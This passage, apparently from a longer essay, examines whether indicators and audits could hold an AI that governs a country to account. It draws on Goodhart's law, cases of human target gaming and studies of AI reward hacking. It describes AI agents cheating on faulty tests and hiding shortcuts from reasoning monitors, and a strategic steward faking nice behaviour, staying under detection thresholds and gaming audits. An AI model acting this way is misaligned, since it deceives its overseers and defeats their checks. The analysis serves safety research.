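Not all of these omissions were gaming. Inspectors also blamed poor training and supervision, and an overworked officer may leave out a crime without thinking about any target. But omissions lower the figures whatever their cause. If the share of crimes that officers leave out rises from 10 to 19 percent, recorded crime falls by 10 percent even though the actual number of crimes hasn't changed.

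### English hospitals and the case for targets

The best evidence that targets can work comes from the English health service. From 2001 the government published ratings of hospitals and other health organisations, based heavily on a few targets, most of them about waiting times. Under this system, which Bevan and Hood call "targets and terror", managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs.

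Waiting times fell quickly. In 2002, 23 percent of emergency patients spent more than four hours in the department, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3 percent did. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting over a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 percent of those on waiting lists in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, none of which used the ratings. Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009), in *Naming & Shaming*, treat England and Wales as a natural experiment because their policies, hospital organisation and resources had been similar until 2001, and the main difference after that was what happened to hospitals that failed.

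Some of the reported improvement was false. Bevan and Hood cite inspectors who found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, and others cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waits. Auditors who spot-checked 41 hospital organisations found that three had deliberately misreported their waiting lists. Across such studies, the share of organisations caught gaming ranged from 7 to 33 percent. These are minimum figures, since nobody checked the data systematically.

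Gaming could also do serious harm. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

But some of the improvement was real. The economist Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland and found that the targets had shortened waits for planned treatment. In a 2010 study, they found no sign that hospitals had done this by neglecting less closely watched work or by sending patients home in worse health. Steven Kelman and John Friedman (2009) studied the four-hour emergency target and found large improvements, with no evidence of the several kinds of distortion that critics had predicted.

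Patients' own accounts fall between the two views. In surveys, the share who said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department rose from 69 percent in 2002/03 to 77 percent in 2004/05, when the official figure was 96 percent. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but even by their estimates, the service improved.

Propper's averages and Bevan and Hood's cases can both be right. Twenty-five people losing their sight at one hospital hardly affects a national measure of patients' health, just as the persecution of one person in ten thousand hardly affects the Human Development Index. The targets also suited their purpose unusually well, because patients want shorter waits for their own sake, and most hospital managers wanted them too.

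Targets are much less reliable when the person being judged does not share their purpose. Bevan and Hood's extreme case is Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical check on his patients' deaths, applied to old records, would have identified him in 1988. But Shipman seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion, and Bevan and Hood think that if he had known the number of deaths that would trigger an investigation, he would probably have stayed below it. A strategic AI steward that knew its judges' thresholds could also avoid crossing them.

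### Governments that control the statistics

A hospital manager can falsify only one hospital's figures, while a national government may control the office that measures its success. In January 2007, Argentina's government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index. Official inflation then stayed low while shoppers saw prices rising fast. A lower figure also reduced what the government owed on inflation-linked bonds.

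The economist Alberto Cavallo measured Argentina's inflation independently by collecting prices from supermarkets' websites. Between 2007 and 2011 these prices rose by about 20 percent a year, while the official inflation rate was about 8 percent. The same method gave results close to the official ones in Brazil, Chile and Colombia, so it probably didn't cause the gap in Argentina.

In 2011 Argentina's government fined private economists for publishing their own estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who were harder to fine, began publishing an average of those estimates instead. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data. After a new government took office in 2015, the statistical office was rebuilt under new management.

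Luis Martínez (2022) used satellite measurements of light at night to test whether autocracies exaggerate their economic growth. Richer places usually use more light, so growth in light is a rough independent check on reported GDP growth. If light increases by 10 percent in both a democracy and an autocracy, but the democracy reports GDP growth of 3 percent and the autocracy reports 4 percent, the extra percentage point might be invented.

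One such pair would prove nothing, because the autocracy might have grown in an industry that uses little light. Martínez therefore compared 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, allowing for differences in their economies and in the quality of their statistical offices. The same increase in light still went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, and the gap was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate. Martínez estimates that the most autocratic governments overstate yearly growth by as much as 35 percent, so they would report true growth of 4 percent as 5.4 percent. Over twenty years, an economy that had grown by 119 percent would appear to have grown by 186 percent.

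### Which of these checks would still work under an AI steward?

Independent measurement exposed Argentina's false inflation figures, gave evidence that autocracies exaggerate their growth, and showed that most of the fall in New York's crime was real. It worked because the people being judged did not control the supermarket websites, the satellites or the insurers' records. In a schools experiment that Campbell describes, contractors whose pay depended on test scores taught pupils the answers, and an outside evaluator found out. A steward that ran the satellites and the shops could falsify the check along with the official figure. Even if people kept their own satellites, a steward that knew they estimated growth from night-time light could leave the lights on in empty buildings. Few of the governments in Martínez's data had reason to do this, because hardly anyone was using light to check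 their figures.

An independent check also needs someone who wants to know whether the figures are accurate. Soviet officials who supervised factories often helped hide fraud because the factories' success counted as their own. Bevan and Hood suspect that, for a similar reason, the British government avoided looking hard for gaming. Evidence that an AI steward's figures were false would likewise embarrass politicians who had campaigned for the handover.

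Some frauds failed because ordinary people could see the truth. In the last days of 1960, Harrison reports, officials in the Soviet city of Chelyabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although the buildings lacked such things as floors, plaster, water and heating, and some lacked roofs. The residents' anger made the scandal public. An AI steward could not easily deceive people about a missing roof, so this check should still work for food, housing and hospital waits, as long as people can compare their experiences, but it would not expose a hidden flaw in the power grid.

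Whistleblowers would be harder to replace. Schoolcraft, Patrick and Evtiukhin knew about the false figures because their employers needed people to do the work. If AI systems recorded the crimes and weighed the meat, perhaps no human would know enough to write to a newspaper. People could keep human clerks and inspectors at important points, but would also need to protect them. Schoolcraft and Evtiukhin were both telling the truth, yet Schoolcraft ended up in a psychiatric ward and Evtiukhin faced a hall full of accusers.

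Competitors may want to expose a rival, as Argentina's opposition did, and they can make a fraud impossible to sustain. Harrison notes that one Soviet province might buy enough meat from its neighbours to meet its target, but the provinces could not all do this at once. Under a single steward with no opposition, nobody would have a rival's motive to expose it. Several stewards from rival companies might watch one another, unless they gained more by agreeing not to.

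The last check, the limited skill of the people gaming the target, is the least likely to work against an AI. The ambulance services' falsification was detectable because their records showed an implausible number of calls answered in just under eight minutes and very few in just over eight. A more skilful forger would have spread the altered times to look natural, which would be a simple calculation for a capable AI.

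Human frauds also become harder to hide as more people join them. The largest case in Harrison's party records involved 76 officials. If each had independently had a 1 percent chance of exposing the fraud in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would have been 53 percent. With five people, it would have been 5 percent. Harrison's court records contain surprisingly few groups of three to five, which may mean that groups of that size were best at avoiding detection because they were large enough to cover for one another but small enough to keep a secret.

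A steward made up of a million copies of one model might have no such limit. The copies would not need ten years of favours to trust one another, as Larionov's circle did. Their decisions would also not be independent, so if one copy was willing to falsify a death register, most of the others probably would be too. This similarity could help people if the model was honest, because hardly any copy would then take part. But investigators could no longer assume that a very large fraud would eventually include someone who talked.

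## Why might an AI satisfy the indicators and fail their purpose?

An AI steward could produce good figures and bad results without deceiving anyone, by searching very hard for whatever improves the figures. The officials in Ryazan, by contrast, knew that much of their meat did not exist. The economist Charles Goodhart described the underlying problem in 1975, when he wrote of British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The familiar version about measures and targets is a later rewording. The original is more exact about what collapses, which is the link between a figure and what it used to indicate. The figure itself can stay accurate.

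### Four ways the link can break

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Imagine that a steward tries 1,000 health programmes, each in a different town, and adopts the one with the largest gain in life expectancy. The winner is probably a good programme, but it probably also got lucky, because every town's figures vary by chance. Choosing the highest score also selects for error in the score, an effect called regressional Goodhart. If the average programme does nothing, and luck varies as much as the programmes' real effects, then a programme that seemed to add two years really adds about one. This affects every imperfect measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that it is the easiest form of Goodhart's law to deal with, since a steward can estimate how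 much of a score is luck and discount it.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a measure beyond the range in which anyone has observed it alongside the goal. Countries with less crime are usually better places to live, but no country has ever had no crime, and a steward that pushed the rate to zero might have to keep everyone at home under guard. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed the gauge was built for. The relationship between the measure and the goal can change suddenly, which makes this failure harder to anticipate than one caused by chance.

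In causal Goodhart, the steward changes an indicator in a way that doesn't advance the goal. People are more likely to vote if they think their vote matters, so turnout is a reasonable sign of political influence. If the steward paid everyone to vote, turnout would rise without giving people more influence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from AI training. Informative answers tend to be long, so an AI that aims for a score based partly on length will write longer answers without making them more informative.

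Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with different aims. Suppose people judge a strategic steward by life expectancy, and it can choose between two hospital systems that lengthen lives equally. It builds the one that nobody else could run. People who keep whatever lengthens lives then unintentionally select for their own dependence on the steward. Incentives can have a similar effect. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras. A steward credited for every epidemic it stopped would have a reason to let epidemics start.

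Only adversarial Goodhart needs an agent with aims of its own. A perfectly kind steward could go wrong in the other three ways.

### Why the best score can be a bad sign

How much damage a hard search does depends on how large the errors in the measure can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure M as the sum of the goal G and an error ξ (xi):

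M = G + ξ.

They then keep only the options with the highest M and work out how good those options really are. The answer depends on how heavy the tails of G and ξ are, meaning how often extreme values occur. Height has light tails because nobody is ten times as tall as average, while wealth has heavy tails because some people are many thousands of times richer than average.

Suppose each plan's true benefit lies between 0 and 1. Most plans' scores are accurate, but one plan in 10,000 has a loophole that adds 10 to 1,000 points to its score. A ministry that compares ten plans has a 0.1 percent chance of encountering a loophole, and the plan it picks will have an average benefit of about 0.91. A steward that compares a million plans will find about 100 with loopholes and pick one of them. That plan's average benefit is about 0.5, the same as if the steward had picked at random.

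El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law weak when further selection by the measure stops helping the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. They prove what happens for several kinds of tail, assuming that the error is independent of the goal:

- If both goal and error follow the bell curve, the correlation between measure and goal among the top options fades extremely slowly.
- If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, the goal rises to a plateau and stays there, which is the weak law.
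- If the goal has an upper limit and the error has a heavy tail like that of wealth, the goal first rises and then falls back to the level of a random choice. This is the strong law.
- If both have heavy tails, the heavier one decides. The measure remains excellent at the top if the goal's tail is heavier, and can become negatively correlated with the goal if the error's tail is much heavier.

The negative correlation can arise even when errors are independent of a plan's worth. Suppose a plan's score is its worth plus an error, and it needs a score of 10 to be considered. A worthless plan passes only with an error of at least 10, while a plan worth 1 needs an error of at least 9. If the errors have a typical heavy tail, those of at least 10 average 15, and those of at least 9 average 13.5. The worthless plans that pass therefore score 15 on average, and the plans worth 1 that pass score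 14.5.

For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb. If ρ (rho) is the overall correlation between measure and goal, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller top fraction than

√(1/ρ² − 1).

By a rough rule, an indicator that has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, which would be very high for a social indicator, can guide selection down to about the top 49 percent of plans. A correlation of 0.99 supports selecting the top 14 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent requires 0.99995, and selecting the best of 1,000 plans requires 0.9999995. The rule is far too pessimistic for distributions with light tails, where extreme values are rare. If the goal and the error both followed a bell curve, an indicator with a correlation of 0.99 would stay informative until the steward was choosing roughly the best plan in 50 billion.

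Errors in a steward's indicators are most likely to have heavy tails where the steward controls the measuring. Honest counting errors are mostly small and numerous, and sums of many small independent errors tend towards the bell curve, which has light tails. But whoever controls the death register can enter any number, so falsification can produce errors of any size.

The indicators' errors may also have heavy tails when the steward changes the people it measures. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users gradually get hooked on its recommendations. The measure correctly recorded what users wanted at the start but underestimated how easily they got hooked. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version scored 56,539 on the goal, but the version with the highest measured score reached only 986. El-Mhamdi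 and Hoang say that such a simple model isn't compelling evidence about real systems. Still, a steward that ran schools and news services for decades would change people far more than video recommendations do.

### When large errors go with bad outcomes

The independence assumption is doubtful for a government, because a steward that has done something terrible has more to hide. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption and examines two cases.

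In the first case, the goal and the error both follow a bell curve, and the goal varies more than the error. Dependence between them then changes how fast the goal rises with the score, but the goal still rises. Suppose the goal has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.5. If they are independent, the goal rises by about 0.67 points for each extra point of score. If the error tends to be larger when the goal is higher (a covariance of 0.2), the rise is 0.63 points, and if it tends to be smaller (a covariance of −0.2), the rise is 0.73. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of the law because the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the score among top options still fades to zero.

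In the second case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is low. Selecting for high scores then drives the goal down to its minimum, whereas with independent errors it only fell back to average. (Majka and El-Mhamdi call the law "strong" only when this collapse happens, and "weak" if the goal merely stays below its maximum.) Lighter tails make the goal fall faster here, which reverses the earlier pattern. Once the cut-off score is high, raising it tenfold divides the expected goal by about 300 for one heavy-tailed error and by 10,000 for one with a somewhat lighter tail. This happens because a huge error is stronger evidence that the goal is close to zero when the tail is lighter.

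That is one constructed example, and nobody has shown that real indicators behave like it. But the example resembles a situation in which an AI steward's most impressive reports come from the places it has treated worst.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can find the breaking point in advance. People would have to compare the measure with the true goal to know the tail of the error, but they use a measure because they can't write the true goal down. Maier and colleagues consider the strong law a plausible default for general-purpose AI and want a limit on how hard developers optimise such systems. The theorems cover only a few families of distributions, so calling the strong law the default is a judgement. This uncertainty is still a reason for caution, because a steward's scores would keep rising after the breaking point and people would see no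 sign of it.

### A society that gets what it measures

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how this might happen across a whole society. Someone can use trial and error to find messages that persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help Bob decide whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. People already find measurable goals easier to pursue than hard-to-measure ones, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap because it can try an enormous number of strategies and keep whatever scores best.

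One of his examples is the difference between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. AI systems running a police force to lower complaints and make people feel safer might begin by catching more burglars. Eventually they would find that hiding the force's failures, suppressing complaints and intimidating citizens also work. At first people would notice and improve the measures. As the systems grew more complex, though, people would find the measures too hard to repair and would hand that job to AI systems that also pursue something measurable.

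Christiano does not assume that any AI is malicious or has a plan. He expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while. Some might still sense trouble and push for reform, but a country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

This is only a scenario, and it includes no estimate of how fast the gap would grow. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the scenario is likely enough to worry about, but does not present its three objections as decisive. One reason for doubt is that AI also makes measuring cheaper. Inspectors with AI tools could interview every burglary victim in a country, while a human force could afford only a small survey. The scenario becomes much less likely if such tools improve faster than the ways to game them and the people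 who use them are independent of the police.

### Do current AI systems exploit measures?

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set adversarial Goodhart aside because its models were not powerful enough to manipulate the measure deliberately. Current models are powerful enough, and some of them deliberately manipulate measures.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised the model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but this did not mean that it took fewer. The share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who judged the model by its admissions would have seen a great improvement, when those admissions had become a worse guide to its behaviour.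 Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. People who punished a steward for every near miss it reported could make the same mistake.

Cheating can also spread from one AI to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with a defective automated test. They had instructions not to circumvent the test and could report it instead (Newsroom America, *THE CAT ANOMALY #4*, 2026). Among agents that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

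Having an AI reviewer reject the cheats helped little, as 34 percent of agents still went on to cheat. The cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen a cheat succeed cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over successive rounds after Vaid planted one violation, although warnings from honest agents slowed the increase.

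Other results are less alarming. In 84 of Vaid's trials, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat succeed, and according to Newsroom America it recognised every time that the test was faulty. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, hid an approved cheat in an ordinary software project and ran Anthropic's coding agent on it 200 times. None of the runs copied or removed the cheat. Mawer concludes that cheating spreads through the rules for accepting work, not through the code that agents read. If so, a public that rewarded a steward for good figures without asking how it got them would create the conditions in which cheating spreads.

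In a more natural case, Google DeepMind set 100 Gemini agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the grading system, and the trick spread in 27 minutes, according to *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026). Fourteen percent of the agents cheated despite instructions not to, and about a quarter reported the cheating. This is some evidence against the fear that a steward's copies would all join in a fraud or all keep quiet about it.

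These results are only limited evidence about how an AI would govern. A model that cheats on a broken test, which hurts nobody, might still refuse to falsify a death register. Vaid also built the flaw into the task and usually planted the first cheat. But Vaid could count the cheats because the right answer was known. Nobody has such an answer for governing a country, and a steward would have years to find flaws that its judges had never thought of. The experiments show that some current models exploit a measure even against instructions, but not how often a steward would. The differences between models suggest that this would depend heavily on which model people chose.

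### Wouldn't a benevolent AI ignore the number?

A supporter of handover can reply that all this applies only to AI systems that care about scores. A benevolent steward would understand that people measure infant mortality because they want babies to live. It would gain nothing by relabelling deaths, and it would report a faulty measure, as Opus 5.5 did with the defective test. A good doctor likewise doesn't let a patient go blind to meet a target for new appointments.

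All of that may be true of a benevolent steward, but people wanted the indicators in order to find out whether the steward is benevolent, so it would be circular to trust the figures on the assumption that it is. The steward's understanding of the indicators' purpose doesn't show that it is benevolent either, because a strategic steward would understand the purpose equally well and could use that understanding to work out which failures nobody would notice.

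Christiano describes how such a steward might arise. Developers search through many possible AI systems and keep those that do well. A system that seeks influence would also do well, because doing well would gain it influence. If people then give more power to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks power. Christiano says he doesn't know how often developers would come across such systems. Many goals could lead an AI to seek influence, so such systems might be common. But developers improve systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was capable enough to pretend.

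The reply is stronger if people have other evidence of benevolence, such as a reliable way to read an AI's aims from its internal workings. The indicators would then only have to catch honest mistakes, which is easier. They would still be needed, because a benevolent steward can't observe wellbeing directly either. It has to choose between plans using its own measures, and if it compares a million plans, it may unintentionally pick one that scores well without improving wellbeing.

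### Trained on the indicators, kept for them, or only described by them

The danger that an AI will satisfy the indicators but fail their purpose also depends on how the indicators affect it. Developers might train the AI on the indicators, people might use them to decide whether to keep the AI, or researchers might use them only to describe how it rules.

Training is the most direct way an AI could come to satisfy the indicators without being benevolent. If developers let the AI govern millions of simulated countries and adjusted it towards whatever raised the figures, it could learn to exploit a flaw in an indicator without knowing that the indicator existed. Maier and colleagues describe an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game for points and circled endlessly through the checkpoints instead of finishing the race. They add that training may not even produce an AI that pursues the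 measure. An AI trained to recognise insects in photographs may instead recognise leaves, because most of the insects were sitting on them. A steward might likewise learn to pursue something that accompanied low infant mortality in the simulations, such as full hospitals, and keep pursuing it where the two no longer went together. Good figures on the indicators used in training would be very weak evidence of benevolence, since the training had selected for them.

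If people use a steward's record only to decide whether to keep or dismiss it, the statistical problem is milder, because choosing the best of five stewards is much weaker selection than choosing the best of a million plans. But the steward now knows that its future depends on its record, so the main danger becomes deliberate manipulation of the indicators (adversarial Goodhart). Even a benevolent steward might conclude that hiding one bad year was kind if it believed that its replacement would let thousands of people die.

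A steward has no reason to game an indicator that only describes its rule. For example, a historian might calculate how tall children grew under a steward that no longer governs, using records that nobody had thought of as a test. Such figures are the most trustworthy, but it is hard to keep an indicator purely descriptive. Once voters read the historian's book, the next steward will know that they care about height. Developers may also include the book in the next model's training data.

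## Would measuring more things close the gap?

People who catch an AI steward exploiting one indicator could add another. If a low crime rate turns out to result from intimidation, for example, they could measure intimidation too. How well this works depends on what happens to the goods they still don't measure.

### What happens to a good that nobody measures

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI that changes the world for people who value several goods. The people can describe only some of those goods to the AI, which then keeps improving its score on the ones they described. All the goods draw on the same limited resources, and each has a minimum level it can't fall below.

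Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every unmeasured good ends up at its minimum. If an unmeasured good were still above its minimum, even an AI with nothing against that good could improve its score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise a measured one.

Suppose there are four goods: health, income, free speech and contestation. Each starts at 0, and true welfare is their sum. Resources limit them so that

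e^health + e^income + e^speech + e^contestation ≤ 4.

With every good at 0, the left side is 4, so the society is using everything it has. People measure the first three goods and leave out contestation, which has a floor of −5. The steward lowers contestation to −5, where it uses e^(−5), or 0.007, of the 4 units. The other 3.993 units support the three measured goods at ln(3.993 ÷ 3), or 0.286 each. The measured total rises from 0 to 0.86, while true welfare falls from 0 to 0.86 − 5 = −4.14.

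The steward gains very little from most of that damage. If the floor were −10, lowering contestation from −5 to −10 would add only 0.005 to the measured total but reduce true welfare by almost 5.

With the floor at −5 for every good, measuring more of them does help:

| Goods measured | Measured total | True welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.38 | −13.62 |
| 2 | 1.38 | −8.62 |
| 3 | 0.86 | −4.14 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

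But omitting a single good can be disastrous. In their second theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the AI will end up at any given bad outcome, or somewhere worse, if an omitted good's floor is low enough. This holds for every incomplete list of goods exactly when, for any given level of utility, the possible states at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or below that level. The example meets this condition because no good can rise above ln 4, or about 1.39, so gains in three goods can't make up for an unlimited loss in the fourth.

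If the floor were −0.5, true welfare would fall by only 0.13. People who care little about contestation would set its floor near 0 and could accept leaving it out. Someone who agrees with Amodei that no gain in efficiency justifies giving up self-determination would set the floor extremely low.

A steward that maximizes only the measured total would still lower contestation, even if it created so much wealth that, as a supporter of handover might argue, it didn't need to sacrifice anything. Suppose it doubles the limit from 4 to 8. If it leaves contestation at 0, the measured total and true welfare both reach 2.54. If it lowers contestation to −5, the measured total reaches 2.94 and true welfare is −2.06.

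A better objection is that goods sometimes support one another instead of competing. In India, for example, a ruler who wanted to prevent famine had a reason to keep the press free. Similarly, if contestation helped a steward find its mistakes, the steward might protect contestation to improve the health figures. That reason weakens as the steward becomes able to find its mistakes without help.

### Why effort moves to measured tasks

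Economists had studied a human version of this problem thirty years earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would drill the basic skills that the test covered and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily check whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. They assume the builder is happy to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the owner asks. Any bonus for punctuality then moves all the builder's attention to punctuality. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured qualities, the best contract is a fixed wage, even though the owner values finishing on time.

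Employers can also restrict what workers do instead of rewarding results. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict that a salesperson on commission will be freer to do personal business during working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. People could treat an AI steward like the bureaucrat, giving it narrow powers and no reward for better figures. But the fixed wage works because the worker is willing to do unrewarded work, and a strategic steward may not be.

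Their theory also supports putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. An AI could run hospitals and be held accountable for the results, while people who gained nothing from better hospital figures handled appeals against its decisions.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI. In their model, an AI responds partly to its evaluation and partly to what people value. Suppose people value two tasks equally but measure only one, and quadrupling the effort on either task doubles the result. An AI that responded only to what people value would split its effort equally. If half of its motivation came from the evaluation, it would put 80 percent of its effort into the measured task. If a tenth did, it would put in 55 percent. A mostly benevolent steward would therefore still neglect unmeasured goods somewhat,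 though much less.

Wang and Huang argue that keeping up with a more capable AI requires a rapidly growing number of measurements, because its tools can interact. If each tool and each pair of tools needs one check, 10 tools need 55 checks and 100 tools need 5,050. Inspectors who could do five checks per tool would cover 91 percent in the first case and 10 percent in the second. A steward's powers over hospitals, electricity and the police could interact in the same way. But the calculation depends on how many interactions matter, and inspectors could concentrate on the dangerous ones.

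### How much can independent checks achieve?

In the four-goods example, every published figure was accurate. More measurements help more against false figures. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, considers several separate channels for verifying what an AI reports. If the channels are independent, and getting caught costs the AI at least what it would gain by lying, the share of claims that are profitably false can't exceed the product of the channels' miss rates. Five channels that each catch half of all false claims would let through

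0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.031,

or about 3 percent.

If all five channels read data that the steward supplies, a false entry in the original record can pass every one of them. Suppose the steward can falsify the shared data perfectly for 20 percent of its false claims, and the channels check the other 80 percent independently. To catch half of all false claims, each channel must catch 62.5 percent of the detectable ones. The share that gets past all five is then

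0.20 + 0.80 × 0.375⁵ = 0.206.

That is about 21 percent, although each channel looks as good as before. Adding a hundred more channels could not bring it below 20 percent. People would do better to create one record that the steward never handles, such as a count of burials by local volunteers.

Su warns that independence also fails if the AI can influence which channel checks it. In Su's simulation, replacing a review based on several measures with one based on a single measure raised the share of false claims only from 11.5 to 11.7 percent, while removing verification raised it to 13.7 percent. The simulated agent follows rules that Su chose, so these figures don't predict how a real AI would behave. Su also points out that the method limits gaming of the review but doesn't correct a wrong objective. For example, five perfect channels could confirm that health, income and speech had improved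 without measuring contestation at all.

### Several AI judges can share a mistake

Developers have tried something similar when training AI. They often use a reward model, which learns from people's ratings to score an AI's answers, and the AI then learns to produce answers that score well. If one reward model has a flaw that the AI can exploit, averaging several might help.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested groups of five reward models. In one experiment, a system wrote many summaries of a text and kept the one that scored highest. When a single reward model scored the summaries, a larger reward model rated the chosen summary above the original system's in 85.3 percent of cases. The figure was 87.3 percent with five reward models that shared their early training on general text, and 90 percent with five that had gone through that training separately.

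All five could still make the same mistake. When the researchers trained an AI assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers became lists, compared with only about 8 percent of the answers that people had rated. Summaries roughly doubled in length. The reward models had each learned to favour these features, so averaging their scores did not help.

A later paper, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, supports this conclusion. It proves that averaging reward models can reduce this kind of exploitation and calculates how quickly the benefit grows.

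The guarantee in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) requires the average score to be close to what people really want, measured on the kind of answers the AI gave before this training. Training can move an AI far from those answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned from the combined judgement of four models, including itself. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first, then fell with longer training while the judges' combined score kept rising.

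Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a formula for how many independent judges a group is really worth. If J equally accurate judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ (rho), the group is worth

J ÷ (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7, and even a million are worth only 2.

Agreement among the judges can't reveal the errors they share. If all of them rate a policy 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and they have all overrated it by 5 points. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't separate these cases, so people need an outside measure of quality. Afrin and Shihab recommend using two such measures with unrelated errors, because if there were only one, its errors would look like a mistake shared by all the judges.

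### Secret indicators and random audits

People might keep indicators secret or change them at random to stop a steward from exploiting them. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wanted civil service candidates not to know which parts of the syllabus an examination would cover. Bevan and Hood suggested the same approach for English hospitals.

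Suppose a steward has 10 units of effort, and each unit yields 1.2 points in hospitals or 1 point in courts. At the end of the year, people will toss a coin to decide which of the two to judge it on. If it puts everything into hospitals, it scores 12 or 0, for an average of 6. If it splits its effort equally, it scores 6 or 5, for an average of 5.5. A steward that cares only about its average score will neglect the courts, but one that wants to avoid scoring 0 will work on both.

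Ederer and colleagues prove that a secret scheme can work better than an announced one, but only if the agent dislikes risk enough, knows something about its tasks that its employer doesn't, and serves its employer much better by balancing its effort across them. A strategic steward that could lose power after one bad result might fit this description well, but it might also guess the indicators from the inspectors' questions. Choosing indicators at random also can't protect contestation if it isn't on the list of possible indicators.

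Keeping the indicators secret would also create a political problem, because critics and admirers could no longer judge the steward from the same records. People could reduce this problem by publishing each set of indicators after using it and then choosing a new one.

Random audits keep the indicators public and make only the inspections unpredictable. If 50 of 1,000 hospitals falsify their death registers, inspecting 10 hospitals at random has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one, and inspecting 100 has over a 99 percent chance. But if only one hospital falsifies its register, inspecting 100 has just a 10 percent chance of finding it. The steward also mustn't learn which hospitals the inspectors have chosen, or it could correct those registers before the inspection.

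The threat of an audit deters lying only if the penalty for getting caught is large enough. If an undetected lie gains the steward 1 point and inspectors catch one lie in ten, the penalty has to be at least 9 points for lying to gain nothing on average. People may be unable to impose such a penalty on a steward they can't remove.

### Minimum levels and a less thorough search

A steward that must reach a minimum level of each measured good, and gets nothing for exceeding it, has less reason to sacrifice unmeasured goods. In the four-goods example, a minimum of 0 for health, income and speech leaves enough resources to keep contestation at 0. Lowering contestation would not improve the steward's score, though the steward may have other reasons to lower it.

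High minimums bring the problem back. If people demand at least 0.2 for each measured good, those goods use 3.66 of the 4 units, so contestation is at most −1.09 and true welfare at most −0.49. Good services may also decline towards the minimum, the threshold effect that Bevan and Hood describe.

A minimum works best when it covers contestation. Guaranteeing that contestation never falls below −0.5 would limit the loss in the example to 0.13, even if the score omitted contestation. Someone other than the steward would have to enforce that guarantee.

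People could also limit how hard the steward searches for high scores. AI developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its behaviour before training. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this can limit exploitation of the reward model's errors but doesn't correct them, and that it also holds back real improvements. Similarly, a steward restricted to policies that some human government had already tried would be safer but less useful.

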